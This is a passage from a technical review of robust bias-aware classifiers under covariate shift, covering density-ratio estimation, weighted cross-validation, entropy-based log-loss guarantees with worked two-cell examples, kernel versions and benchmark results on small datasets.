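A single ε gives every statistic the same slack, although some averages are harder to estimate than others. Segovia-Martín and colleagues give each statistic its own slack, so that the penalty is heavier on coefficients whose averages are poorly estimated. Their constraints compare averages over source examples with averages over target inputs, and in a finite sample it may be impossible to satisfy all of them at once. They therefore choose the smallest total slack for which at least one label distribution satisfies every constraint. This guarantees that the game has a solution, but the slack may be too small to cover the sampling error.

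### Estimating the density ratio

Everything so far has assumed that r(x) is known. Liu and Ziebart treated its estimation in 2014 as a separate problem and expected methods developed for reweighting to be useful for it. The obvious approach, estimating the source and target densities separately and dividing one by the other, becomes difficult with many input variables because estimating the densities then requires a great deal of data.

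A classifier can estimate the ratio directly. The analyst pools the source and target inputs, discards the source labels, and trains a logistic classifier to tell which of the two samples each input came from. Bayes' rule converts its output into the density ratio:

r(x) = [P(source | x) / P(target | x)] · [number of target inputs / number of source inputs]

For example, suppose 1,000 Xbox respondents include 70 women, and 1,000 voters from the census include 530. A woman from the pooled sample is a respondent with probability 70/600, or 11.7%. Dividing this by 88.3%, the probability that she is a voter from the census, gives 0.13, which is the correct ratio of 7% to 53%. The second factor matters when the samples differ in size. With 4,000 voters, the classifier's odds drop to 0.033, and multiplying by 4, the ratio of the sample sizes, gives 0.13 again.

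Menon and Ong confirm in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation* that estimating class probabilities and density ratios are linked through Bayes' rule as the data grow. In a finite sample, the result depends on what the domain classifier can represent. Liu and Ziebart gave their domain classifier only the input variables, without squares or products, and judged this enough in most cases. The logarithm of the estimated ratio is then a linear function of the inputs, which is correct for two bell curves of equal width. But if source and target are both centred at zero with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a linear function can't separate them, and the estimated ratio is about 1 everywhere. The true ratio at x = 5 is about 0.00004. The robust classifier would make a fully confident prediction there when it should have predicted 50%. Adding the square of x solves this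 problem.

Regularization of the domain classifier matters as well. A heavy penalty pulls its output towards the overall proportions of the two samples, which pulls every ratio towards 1 and turns the robust classifier back into logistic regression. With too light a penalty, the domain classifier may separate the two samples almost perfectly by chance. Target inputs then get ratios near zero and uniform predictions. In their 2017 paper, Liu and Ziebart set the penalty with a formula based on sampling error:

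penalty = D · [1 + (2 + √2) · √(ln(1/σ))] / √(2m)

Here m is the number of examples, σ is the permitted probability that the associated error bound fails, and D is the diameter of the space of statistics. With D = 1, σ = 0.05 and 200 examples, the penalty is 0.35. They rescaled every input to lie between 0 and 1 and estimated D as the largest range of any single input. With 18 inputs, D can be as large as √18, or 4.2, so their penalty may have been smaller than the bound requires. Liu and colleagues instead chose the penalty by cross-validation, which is legitimate for this step because the domain classifier has labelled examples from both samples, so its own training data are not shifted.

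The ratios can also be limited directly. In their 2014 experiments, Liu and Ziebart used rough estimates of both densities and bounded the ratio to limit the effect of errors. With an upper bound of 4, a score difference of 1 would never yield a probability above 98.2%. A lower bound above zero makes the method less cautious, because it leaves some confidence even at inputs with no source examples.

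Later versions of the robust classifier train a neural network for the ratio together with the classifier itself.

### Choosing settings without target labels

An analyst still has to choose the amount of slack, the statistics and perhaps the bounds on the ratio, usually by cross-validation. The analyst splits the labelled data into, say, five parts, trains on four, measures the loss on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The analyst then chooses the setting with the lowest average loss.

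Under covariate shift, cross-validation estimates the loss on the source, because the held-out examples come from there. A penalty that does well on them may still leave the classifier overconfident on the target, and cross-validation will not detect this. In 2014 Liu and Ziebart concluded that finding the best penalty by cross-validation was impossible without target labels.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, had proposed a correction that multiplies the loss on each held-out example by its importance weight w(x). A held-out example plays no part in training the classifier it tests, so by the reweighting identity its weighted loss has the same expected value as the loss on a fresh target example. When the procedure holds out one example at a time, the estimate is exactly unbiased for a classifier trained on one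 example fewer. The proof makes no assumption about the loss, the model or the training method, so it also covers the robust classifier.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested the correction on methods that raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, using cross-validation to choose the power. In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to a curve, with 150 source points centred at 1 and a target centred at 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.077 with the weighted version, and 0.069 with the best power in hindsight. In a classification problem with 500 points, the corresponding error rates were 13.2%, 10.8% and 9.0%.

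The results on real data were less striking. The data were 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, whose signals drifted between sessions. The classifier had to tell two intended movements apart. Weighted cross-validation gave a lower error than ordinary cross-validation on three sets and the same error on the other 11. The advantage tended to appear where a person's signals had drifted further. Choosing the power by weighted cross-validation is now common practice, according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*.

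Weighted cross-validation can have high variance, as reweighted training does, because a few held-out examples with large weights can decide which setting wins. Sugiyama and colleagues cautioned that an unbiased estimate does not necessarily select a good setting, and their theory assumes the weights are known. Kaichao You and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that the variance has no upper bound in general. They reduce it with a control variate, a correction based on a correlated quantity whose true average is known. The weights are one such quantity, because they average 1 under the source distribution.

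This is a particular problem for the robust classifier. Its training avoids large weights, but choosing its settings by weighted cross-validation brings them back in the very situations for which Liu and Ziebart designed the method. Both 2017 papers still used weighted cross-validation to choose among five penalties between 2^(−16) and 1, and both acknowledged that the variance could be large. Sampling error already suggests a suitable slack, so it is hard to see why they did this unless the theoretical value proved too cautious or too crude in practice. Neither paper compares the theoretical value with the cross-validated one.

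Segovia-Martín and colleagues choose settings without cross-validation. They pick the setting that gives the lowest value of the game, which is a worst-case loss that the analyst can compute from source averages and unlabelled target inputs. They used this rule for a parameter that limits the size of the weights in their variant. In 21 tests on real data, the error rate was within two percentage points of the rate for the best fixed value they tried.

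The rule can't be used to choose the slack or the number of statistics. Reducing the slack or adding a statistic always shrinks the adversary's set, which can only lower the worst-case loss. Applying the rule to these choices would lead to no slack and as many statistics as possible, and the computed worst case would no longer be a reliable bound on the real loss, so Segovia-Martín and colleagues determine the slack separately.

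How researchers choose settings can affect comparisons between methods as much as the methods do. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz of the related problem of generalizing to unseen domains. In that study, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialized algorithms once all of them followed the same selection procedure. The benchmark tunes every method on source data only, on the grounds that practitioners have nothing else before deployment, and then measures whether the gains persist as the shift grows. The 2017 papers on the robust classifier tuned logistic regression by ordinary cross-validation and the other methods by weighted cross-validation, so part of any gap between logistic regression and the others may come from the tuning.

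## What the classifier guarantees

If the true label probabilities lie in the adversary's set and the density ratios are correct, the robust classifier's expected log-loss on the target distribution equals the average entropy of its predictions there. Estimating that entropy takes only unlabelled target inputs, so an analyst can estimate the expected loss before labelling any target examples. When the averages are measured on a finite sample, the equality becomes a bound that holds with high probability. The guarantee covers very little beyond the average log-loss.

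### The same loss whatever the truth

The proof uses the same cancellation as the training gradient, P_trg(x) · r(x) = P_src(x). For any conditional label distribution A, substituting the classifier's formula into the expected target log-loss gives, with natural logarithms,

loss(A, P_θ) = Σ_x P_trg(x) · ln Z(x) − Σ_x P_src(x) · Σ_y A(y|x) · θ·f(x,y)

The second sum is θ times the source averages of the statistics under A, which equal c for every member of Ξ, so

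loss(A, P_θ) = E_trg[ln Z(x)] − θ·c, for every A in Ξ

The right-hand side does not depend on A. P_θ is in Ξ, and its expected loss against itself is its entropy, so the common value is the target entropy of P_θ. Grünwald and Dawid call a predictor with the same expected loss against every member of a set an equalizer rule.

Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015) prove in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* that the expected target log-loss is at most the target entropy if the truth lies in Ξ. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, which yields only an inequality, but the substitution above shows that the two are equal when the averages are exact.

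The entropy of a prediction can't exceed log2 of the number of labels at any input, so the average entropy can't either. This maximum is the loss of the uniform baseline, so the classifier never does worse than the baseline if the true distribution lies in Ξ. It does strictly better unless the uniform distribution reproduces c, in which case θ is zero and the classifier predicts uniformly.

The derivation needs two conditions. First, the target must contain every input that the source contains, or P_trg(x) · r(x) does not recover P_src(x). Segovia-Martín and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of the support condition for reweighting. Second, c must not lie on the boundary of its possible values. If every source label is positive, for example, no finite θ reproduces the average.

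### Two cells and three possible truths

Suppose inputs fall into two cells, A and B. A holds 80% of the source and 20% of the target, and B holds 20% of the source and 80% of the target. The source-to-target density ratio is 4 in A and 0.25 in B. The only statistic is the share of positive labels in the source, 0.84.

The classifier gives a positive label the probability 1/(1 + exp(−4θ)) in A and 1/(1 + exp(−θ/4)) in B. The source average of these must be 0.84, which requires θ ≈ 0.596. The predictions are then 0.916 in A and 0.537 in B, and the target entropy is

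0.2 × 0.417 + 0.8 × 0.996 = 0.880 bits

The true rate of positives in A can be anything from 80% to 100%, and the statistic determines the corresponding rate in B. The table gives the expected target log-loss in bits at the two ends of this range and at one point in the middle. It compares the robust classifier with two predictors that use a single probability for both cells. The unweighted predictor always uses the share of positives in the source, 0.84. The reweighted predictor uses the share of positives in the target, which it would find with unlimited data. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that knows the true rates.

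| True positive rates in A and B | Robust | Unweighted constant | Reweighted constant | True rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.880 | 1.065 | 0.925 | 0.871 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 0.880 | 1.783 | 0.943 | 0.578 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.880 | 0.347 | 0.242 | 0.144 |

The robust losses are equal because the changes in A and B cancel. If the rate in A goes up by one percentage point, the rate in B must go down by four to keep the source share at 0.84. In A, the classifier's loss is 3.44 bits higher on a negative label than on a positive one, so the one-point increase lowers the robust loss by 0.01 × 0.2 × 3.44 = 0.0069 bits. In B, the difference is only 0.215 bits, so the four-point decrease raises the robust loss by 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.215 = 0.0069 bits.

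The protection is clearest in the second row. The unweighted constant predictor gives positives a probability of 84% when only 36% of the target is positive, and it loses far more than the baseline of 1 bit. The third row shows the drawback of the robust classifier, which does not benefit when simple extrapolation from the source is right. Nearly all target labels are positive there, and the robust classifier loses more than twice as much as the unweighted predictor.

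With unlimited data, the reweighted constant's loss is at most 1 bit, reached when exactly half of the target is positive. It does better than the robust classifier once the rate in B exceeds about 65%, because it uses the individual labels in B, while the robust classifier uses only the overall share. Using those labels adds estimation error when the sample is small.

### What 50 examples do to the guarantee

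If the first truth holds and we draw 50 source examples, the standard error of the source share is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 50), or about 0.05. The reweighted estimate of the target share has a standard error of about 0.17, because it depends mostly on the ten or so examples from cell B, each with a weight of 4. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as reweighted training does, reduces this to about 0.12. A sampling error of one standard error in either direction adds about 0.05 bits to the log-loss of the reweighted constant, but less than 0.02 bits to that of the robust classifier.

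The existing guarantees for reweighting are also weak at this sample size. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart note that the bound of Cortes and colleagues can be looser than the uniform baseline. For the two cells, the second moment of the weights is 3.25, so with 50 examples, constant predictors and 95% confidence, the bound adds 2.3 to a loss that can't exceed 1.

The robust classifier also has a weakness if the analyst trusts the measured share completely. The expected number of positives is 42, but about 3% of samples contain at least 47, a share of 0.94. To reproduce 0.94 exactly, the classifier needs θ = 3.39 and a probability above 99.999% in cell A. Its target entropy is then 0.705 bits, but its actual expected loss is 1.194, worse than the baseline.

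Slack prevents this by enlarging Ξ. Liu and colleagues show that if the analyst sets the slack so that the true averages lie within it with probability at least 1 − α, the target entropy bounds the expected loss with at least that probability. The next table uses a sample with 45 positives, which make up a measured share of 0.90. A slack of 0.10 is about the usual 95% margin of error, and 0.19 is the more cautious margin given by Hoeffding's inequality.

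| Slack | Share after slack | Prediction in A | Prediction in B | Target entropy (bits) | Actual expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.564 | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.868 | 0.529 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.758 | 0.518 | 0.959 | 0.905 |

The entropy understates the loss without slack, but it is a valid bound with slack of 0.10 or 0.19, though looser at 0.19. The slack of 0.10 also happens to improve the predictions here, because the sample had too many positives. If the sample had 39 positives instead, the same slack would raise the actual loss from 0.887 to 0.915 bits.

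The slack for each statistic has to grow as more statistics are added, but slowly. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of distributions without covariate shift, and makes each statistic's slack proportional to its standard deviation. For n statistics and a confidence of 1 − δ, the multiplier is √((ln n + ln(2/δ))/2). At 95% confidence, it rises from 1.36 for one statistic to 1.73 for ten and 2.30 for a thousand.

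### The bound with too little slack

An analyst never knows whether the slack was large enough. Segovia-Martín and colleagues prove a bound that holds either way. It covers a family of methods that contains the robust classifier as a special case. Let V be the value of the game that training computes, which is the target entropy, c̃ the measured averages, c the true ones and ε_i the slack for statistic i. Then

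expected loss ≤ V + Σ_i (|c̃_i − c_i| − ε_i) · |θ_i|

If no sampling error exceeds its slack, each term in the sum is zero or negative, so V is a valid bound. If some errors exceed their slack, V can be too low by at most the sum of each excess times the size of that error's coefficient.

For log-loss, their proof gives an exact expression before it takes absolute values:

expected loss = V + Σ_i [(c̃_i − c_i) · θ_i − ε_i · |θ_i|]

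This explains the result for the sample with 47 positives, where the measured share was 0.10 too high and the coefficient was 3.39, so V was too low by 0.339 in natural units, or 0.49 bits. The same error matters far less when the coefficient is small. The penalty on large coefficients therefore protects the guarantee both by widening the adversary's set and by reducing the shortfall in V if the truth still falls outside it.

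In the same expression, the gap between the target entropy and the target log-loss is zero for any choice of statistics if the averages are exact, the density ratios are correct and there is no slack. Adding statistics reduces the entropy, but the gap comes from slack and estimation error. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on the kernel version of the classifier, argue instead that the entropy bounds the loss more tightly as the number of constraints grows. In their illustration, adding second- and third-order statistics to the first-order ones lowered the entropy from 0.93 to 0.73 and the log-loss from 0.74 to 0.53, so the gap hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.20.

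Computing V also requires an average over the target inputs, which the theorem assumes is exact. In practice the analyst estimates it from an unlabelled sample, and the standard error depends on the formula used. In the two-cell example with 50 target inputs, averaging the entropies of the predictions gives a standard error of 0.03 bits. Averaging ln Z(x) and subtracting θ·c gives 0.14 bits, because ln Z(x) differs much more between the cells than the entropy does.

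A second inequality in the same theorem compares the trained classifier with an ideal one, trained without slack on exact averages. If V_∞ and θ_∞ are the ideal classifier's loss and coefficients, then

expected loss ≤ V_∞ + Σ_i ε_i · (|θ_∞,i| − |θ_i|) + Σ_i |c̃_i − c_i| · |θ_∞,i − θ_i|

For the sample with 45 positives and no slack, this gives 0.918 bits. The actual loss was 0.903 and the ideal classifier's was 0.880.

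### An error that shrinks like 1/m

The last term multiplies two errors that both shrink as the sample grows, which suggests that the trained classifier approaches the ideal one quickly. Liu and Ziebart derived such a rate in 2017. With m source examples and n statistics, their bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

WC(θ̂) ≤ WC(θ*) + n · ln(2n/δ) / (4 · M · m)

WC is the worst-case target loss including the penalty, θ̂ are the trained coefficients, and θ* are the coefficients that minimize WC. M is the strong convexity constant, a lower limit on how sharply WC curves upwards in every direction.

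The proof first applies Hoeffding's inequality to each statistic. If the statistics lie between 0 and 1, this limits the squared error of the gradient to n · ln(2n/δ) / (2m). The proof then uses the fact that a strongly convex function exceeds its minimum by at most its squared gradient divided by 2M. Individual averages are accurate only to order 1/√m, but the loss depends on the square of the error, so the bound is of order 1/m.

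For ten statistics, 95% confidence and M = 0.1, the extra loss is at most 0.22 bits with 1,000 examples and at most 0.02 bits with 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the density estimates are accurate and that the predictor's and adversary's moves solve the inner game exactly. The second assumption holds for log-loss, because the exponential formula is the exact solution. The theorem also requires strong convexity, which is harder to satisfy. In the two-cell example, the curvature of the loss is 0.26 at θ = 0.596 but only 0.06 at θ = 1.03, and it falls towards zero as θ grows. A squared Euclidean penalty easily supplies the missing curvature, as Liu and Ziebart observe, but the unsquared penalty that corresponds exactly to slack does not. If the penalty is weak, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Liu and Ziebart's experiments allowed penalties as small as 2^(−16), and if that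 penalty supplied all the curvature, the bound for ten statistics and 1,000 examples would be about 700 bits.

The proof also takes the measured averages c̃ as given, so it does not cover sampling error in the labels, which the slack is meant to handle. And it applies Hoeffding's inequality at coefficients that depend on the same sample, whereas a strict argument would need a bound that holds for all possible coefficients at once. The rate is plausible, but the constant is less reliable.

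The target entropy becomes reliable more slowly than the classifier because its error is θ times the error in c̃, rather than a multiple of that error squared. With 43 positives in the sample and no slack, the classifier's loss is 0.001 bits above the ideal, but the entropy understates that loss by 0.020 bits. With 45 positives, the figures are 0.023 and 0.089 bits.

### Accuracy

A low log-loss does not guarantee a low error rate. In the two-cell example, the classifier's most probable label is positive in both cells. If the true positive rates are 1 and 0.2, this label is correct for only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% of the target, which is worse than random guessing. The log-loss is still 0.880 bits, because the classifier gives the positive label a probability only slightly above 1/2 in cell B.

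The log-loss implies a weak limit on the error rate. With two labels, when the top guess is wrong, the classifier gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 1 bit. The error rate therefore can't exceed the expected loss in bits, which limits it to 88% here.

The worst-case guarantee on accuracy is better for a classifier that draws its label at random from its own probabilities than for one that always chooses the top label. The random classifier's chance of being right is the average probability it gives the true label. This is at least 2^(−loss), because the average of a convex function is never below the function at the average. At a loss of 0.880 bits, this bound is 54%, and the actual figures for the three truths are between 56% and 58%.

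Bondugula and colleagues study a family of losses with a parameter β, ranging from this random-draw error at β = 1 to log-loss as β tends to infinity. They prove that each loss is at least as large as the random-draw error and exceeds it by at most β − 1. This holds for each individual example, so it also holds under covariate shift. When β is near 1, the loss is close to the error, but for log-loss this result does not limit the gap.

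An analyst who mainly cares about errors can use the error rate instead of log-loss as the game's objective. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that minimize the worst-case probability of error. If the true distribution lies in the uncertainty set, that worst case directly bounds the expected error.

### Single inputs and subgroups

The equality between loss and entropy holds for the target as a whole. Within each cell, the loss depends on the truth:

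| True positive rates in A and B | Loss in A (bits) | Loss in B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.471 | 0.982 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 0.127 | 1.069 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.417 | 0.996 |

Under the second truth, the classifier does worse than the uniform baseline in cell B, which makes up 80% of the target, but its good result in A brings the overall average loss down to 0.880. If A and B were two groups of patients, the guarantee would permit the classifier to do worse than the baseline for the larger group.

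No other classifier could guarantee a loss below 1 bit in B from the same statistic. The source share of 0.84 is compatible with rates of 92.5% in A and 50% in B, and no classifier can predict a 50% outcome with an expected loss below 1 bit. A better guarantee for B requires a statistic that measures B.

For two labels, the gap at each input has a simple form. In natural units,

loss at x − entropy at x = −r(x) · s(x) · [P(1|x) − P_θ(1|x)]

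Here s(x) is the score of label 1 minus the score of label 0, and the bracket is the error in the predicted probability. The factor r(x) turns the average over the target into an average over the source, which is zero because the constraint requires the source averages to match. The errors therefore cancel across inputs, but the error at any one input can still be large.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study this kind of self-estimate for predictors in general. They prove that, for two labels, a separate model trained on labelled data can predict a classifier's loss at individual inputs better than the entropy of the classifier's predictions does if and only if the classifier is not multicalibrated. A classifier is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the observed label frequencies within each of many subgroups. In their experiments,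 the separate model improved more on the entropy estimate in subgroups where calibration was worse.

They point out that a predictor that always gives 50% is an exception, because its loss is known whatever the labels are, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Nearly the same is true of the robust classifier where the density ratio is small. It predicts close to 50% there, so the true labels hardly affect its loss. In cell B the loss is 0.90 bits for a positive label and 1.11 for a negative one, compared with 0.13 and 3.57 in cell A. An accurate forecast of the average loss is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are right. Under the second truth, the classifier gives cell B a 54% chance of a positive label when the real figure is 20%.

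Multicalibration offers a different kind of protection, which *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends to covariate shift. The guarantees hold for a range of targets if the functions used to check calibration can approximate the importance weights. The paper cites work in which multicalibrated predictors performed as well as reweighting, and often better, both overall and within subgroups. But checking calibration requires labelled examples from each subgroup, and a source that barely overlaps with the target has few of them.

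The guarantee also does not fix the loss on a particular batch of target examples. Under the first truth, the average loss over 100 examples has a mean of 0.880 bits and a standard error of about 0.05 bits, which comes mostly from the occasional negative label in cell A.

### The best possible classifier

The robust classifier has the lowest worst-case loss over Ξ, but it may be far from the best classifier for the truth. Predicting with the true rates would lower the loss by 0.01 bits under the first truth, 0.30 under the second and 0.74 under the third. More data of the same kind would not close these gaps, because one statistic can't distinguish the three truths even when the analyst knows its average exactly. Richer statistics can close them, and the kernel version has a consistency result on this point.

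Ordinary training can do better if the analyst's family of models contains the true P(y|x), the case in which Shimodaira found weights unnecessary. For a large class of such problems, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that no method can improve on the rate of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The result does not need bounded importance weights. The excess loss shrinks in proportion to

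Tr(I_T · I_S^(−1)) / n

where n is now the number of source examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of source and target, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the model's parameters.

In the two-cell example, a model with a separate rate for each cell is always correctly specified, so the trace is the sum of the importance weights, 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, compared with 2 if there were no shift. By the usual large-sample approximation, the excess loss in nats is half the trace divided by n. With 50 examples that is about 0.06 bits, so under the first truth separate rates would lose about 0.93 bits and the robust classifier about 0.89. With more than roughly 300 examples, separate rates would lose less. Under the other two truths, a few dozen examples are enough for separate rates to do better, because the robust classifier is much further from the best.

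## The statistics that constrain the adversary, and results on small datasets

The adversary must reproduce the source averages of the statistics f(x,y). The choice of these statistics affects how close the robust classifier can get to the best possible one. Logistic regression uses the same functions of input and label, but they affect its predictions differently.

### What the statistics do

In logistic regression, the statistics determine how the model extrapolates. If an analyst uses the label and the label multiplied by age, the log-odds of a positive label are linear in age, even at ages that are rare in the source data. Adding the label multiplied by age squared makes the log-odds quadratic in age, so they can rise or fall steeply outside the range of the data.

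In the robust classifier, each statistic adds a constraint on the adversary. When there are few statistics, the adversary can satisfy them all by making labels nearly certain where target inputs are rare and leaving them uncertain in the rest of the target. Suppose half of the source inputs fall in cell C and half in cell D, 80% of the source labels are positive, and this share is the only statistic. If the target has the same mix of inputs, the classifier predicts an 80% probability of a positive label in both cells. If 90% of the target is in D, it predicts 98.5% in C and 61.5% in D. These predictions still average 80% on the source, but the more confident one applies to only a tenth of the target.

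If the true rate is 80% in both cells, the classifier loses 0.877 bits when it could lose 0.722. Adding a second statistic, the share of positive labels in D, would remove the difference, given enough data to measure it. Liu and Ziebart therefore advise choosing statistics that stop the robust model from "pushing" its certainty away from the target.

In Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional example, adding second- and third-order statistics to the first-order ones (the label and its product with each input) lowered both the target log-loss and the target entropy by about 0.2. The source and target overlap only partly, and the predictions improved most in the overlap. The true boundary between the labels was a straight line, so logistic regression would not have needed the extra statistics, but they helped the robust classifier because they constrained the adversary further.

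More statistics do not help where the source has no inputs, because the prediction there is uniform anyway. The number of statistics also grows quickly with their order. With 20 input variables, there are 1,771 products of up to third order for each label, and the analyst would have to compute all of them for every example.

### The kernel version

Kernel methods avoid this computation. A kernel is a function that returns the inner product of two examples' statistics without listing the statistics:

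K((x,y), (x',y')) = f(x,y) · f(x',y')

For example, if K is (1 + x·x')² when the two labels are equal and zero otherwise, the statistics for each label are the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products, up to constant factors. The MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, which makes about 308,000 statistics for each label, but computing K takes one inner product of two vectors of 784 numbers.

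To use a kernel, the analyst has to write the classifier in terms of K alone. The training gradient shows why this is possible. With m source examples and a penalty of λ‖θ‖², the gradient is zero when

2λθ = c̃ − (1/m) · Σ_i Σ_y P_θ(y|x_i) · f(x_i,y)

The measured averages c̃ are themselves averages over source examples, so θ is a weighted sum of the statistics f(x_i,y). If α_i(y) are the weights in that sum, the score of label y at a new input x, after multiplication by the density ratio, is

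r(x) · Σ_i Σ_y' α_i(y') · K((x,y), (x_i,y'))

The analyst now trains the weights α. The number of weights depends on the sample size and the number of labels, not on how many statistics the kernel represents.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result that uses expectations instead of sample averages. The standard representer theorem, published by Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1971, covers models that minimize a penalized average loss over their training examples. The robust classifier instead minimizes an expected loss over the target, where the labels are unknown. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a 2004 version of the theorem by De Vito and co-authors, which covers expected losses and expresses the solution as an average over the target. Each statistic includes a factor r(x), which turns the target average into a source average, as in the training gradient. The gradient for α then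 compares average kernel values under the true source labels with those under the classifier's own probabilities. Like the gradient for θ, it doesn't require target labels or importance weights.

### Consistency, and the end of caution

With enough statistics, the robust classifier can learn the true P(y|x). Liu and colleagues prove that its expected target log-loss converges to the lowest possible value as the source sample grows, under these conditions:

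- The kernel is bounded and universal, which means that combinations of its statistics can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.
- The penalty λ shrinks to zero, but more slowly than 1/m.
- The density ratios are accurate.

They then show that the error rate also converges to the best possible one if source and target both have positive density at every input. For two labels, a standard inequality guarantees only that a log-loss within 0.01 bits of the minimum keeps the error rate within 12 percentage points of its minimum.

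In this limit, a universal kernel supplies so many constraints that only the true P(y|x) satisfies them all. The adversary has no other choice, so the predictions are no longer conservative and do not depend on the target distribution. Logistic regression with the same kernel also converges to P(y|x) under similar conditions, without weights, because its family of models is rich enough to contain or approximate the truth. Consistency is therefore not an advantage over the alternatives, and the condition on the source density reintroduces the support condition that the robust formula otherwise avoids.

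As the sample grows, the classifier's predictions become confident more slowly where the source is sparse. To predict 90% at an input with r = 1, the classifier needs a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. At an input with r = 0.05, it needs a difference of ln 9 / 0.05, or about 44, because the ratio scales the difference down. The penalty discourages a difference that large until the sample is large.

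In one simulation, Liu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels and used source and target distributions that nearly coincided. With 100 examples and first-order statistics, the noise tilted the boundary between the labels. With 200 to 400 examples and a Gaussian kernel, which is universal, the boundary moved towards the true line. In a second simulation with 10% noise, they repeated each run 20 times with 100 to 300 examples. Kernel reweighting varied more from run to run, because a few noisy examples with large weights could shift its boundary.

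### Four datasets in 2014

Liu and Ziebart first tested the method on four public datasets with two labels each. They drew 50 biased source samples from each dataset by giving its examples random selection probabilities, and used unbiased samples as targets. All methods used the label multiplied by each input and by its square. The published paper shows the average losses only as a graph, but NeurIPS, the conference that accepted it, also published the exchange with the reviewers, in which Liu and Ziebart gave these figures for unbiased targets, in bits:

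| Dataset | Question | Logistic regression | Reweighted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Is it poisonous? | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| Car | Is it acceptable? | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Does X win? | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Nursery | Is the application recommended? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The robust classifier's log-loss was below the uniform baseline of 1 bit on all four datasets, while the other two methods had losses above 1 bit on three. On Nursery, the other two methods did clearly better than the robust classifier, because patterns from the source sample also held in the target and the robust classifier's predictions were too conservative to reflect them.

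One reviewer had doubts because most of the robust results were only marginally better than uniform predictions, and asked whether the artificial shifts had made the task too hard. The objection is fair, since a forecaster who always gives 63% to one label and is right 63% of the time loses 0.95 bits, so the result on Mushroom reflects very little knowledge. Liu and Ziebart replied that even a small but statistically significant gain was hard to achieve on these tasks, and that real systems need classifiers that can output "I don't know". But a uniform predictor does that too, with no training. Car provides better evidence, because the robust loss there was 0.78 bits and both rival methods did worse than the baseline. Reweighting did better on some of the 50 Car samples but far worse on many.

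They also reported giving the competing methods the best penalty in hindsight. A heavy enough penalty sets every coefficient to zero and gives a log-loss of exactly 1 bit, so they must not have tried penalties that heavy.

### Six datasets in 2017

Liu and colleagues compared linear and kernel versions of the three methods on six datasets. For Vehicle, Segment and Sat, they split the data at the mean of one variable and sampled the source unevenly from one side. For Abalone, which sorts shellfish into three classes, they used infants as the source and adults as the target. For two pairs of MNIST digits, they added noise to the test images. They used 200 source and 200 target examples for the first four datasets and 2,000 of each for MNIST. They repeated each experiment 20 times, except for Abalone, for which they mention no repetition. The kernel was polynomial of order 2, which is not universal,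 so the consistency theorem does not cover these experiments.

The table gives the average target log-loss in bits:

| Dataset | Uniform baseline | Kernel robust | Kernel logistic | Kernel reweighted | Linear robust | Linear logistic | Linear reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (4 labels) | 2.00 | 1.92 | 16.41 | 87.69 | 1.94 | 8.15 | 4.94 |
| Segment (7) | 2.81 | 2.53 | 9.62 | 83.75 | 2.55 | 4.37 | 4.01 |
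| Sat (7) | 2.81 | 2.44 | 205.27 | 111.57 | 2.57 | 13.27 | 8.95 |
| Abalone (3) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 1.59 | 8.73 | 2.09 |
| MNIST, 7 or 9 (2) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 (2) | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

On every dataset, the kernel robust classifier was significantly better than each alternative or not significantly worse. But on Abalone its loss was almost exactly log2 3, so its probabilities were no better than a uniform guess over three classes, and on Vehicle its loss was only 0.08 bits lower than the baseline's.

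The kernel results support the claim about statistics. Adding second-order terms never raised the robust classifier's loss, although it sometimes lowered it by only 0.01 or 0.02 bits. The same terms doubled the loss of logistic regression on Vehicle and raised it from 13 to 205 bits on Sat. Liu and colleagues explain that the density ratio moderates the robust predictions and so acts like a regularizer, whereas the other methods extrapolate the extra terms without reducing their effect.

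The accuracy figures are much closer together:

| Dataset | Random guessing | Kernel robust | Kernel logistic | Kernel reweighted | Linear robust | Linear logistic | Linear reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 25% | 38% | 37% | 33% | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Segment | 14% | 71% | 70% | 37% | 67% | 68% | 36% |
| Sat | 14% | 33% | 30% | 28% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
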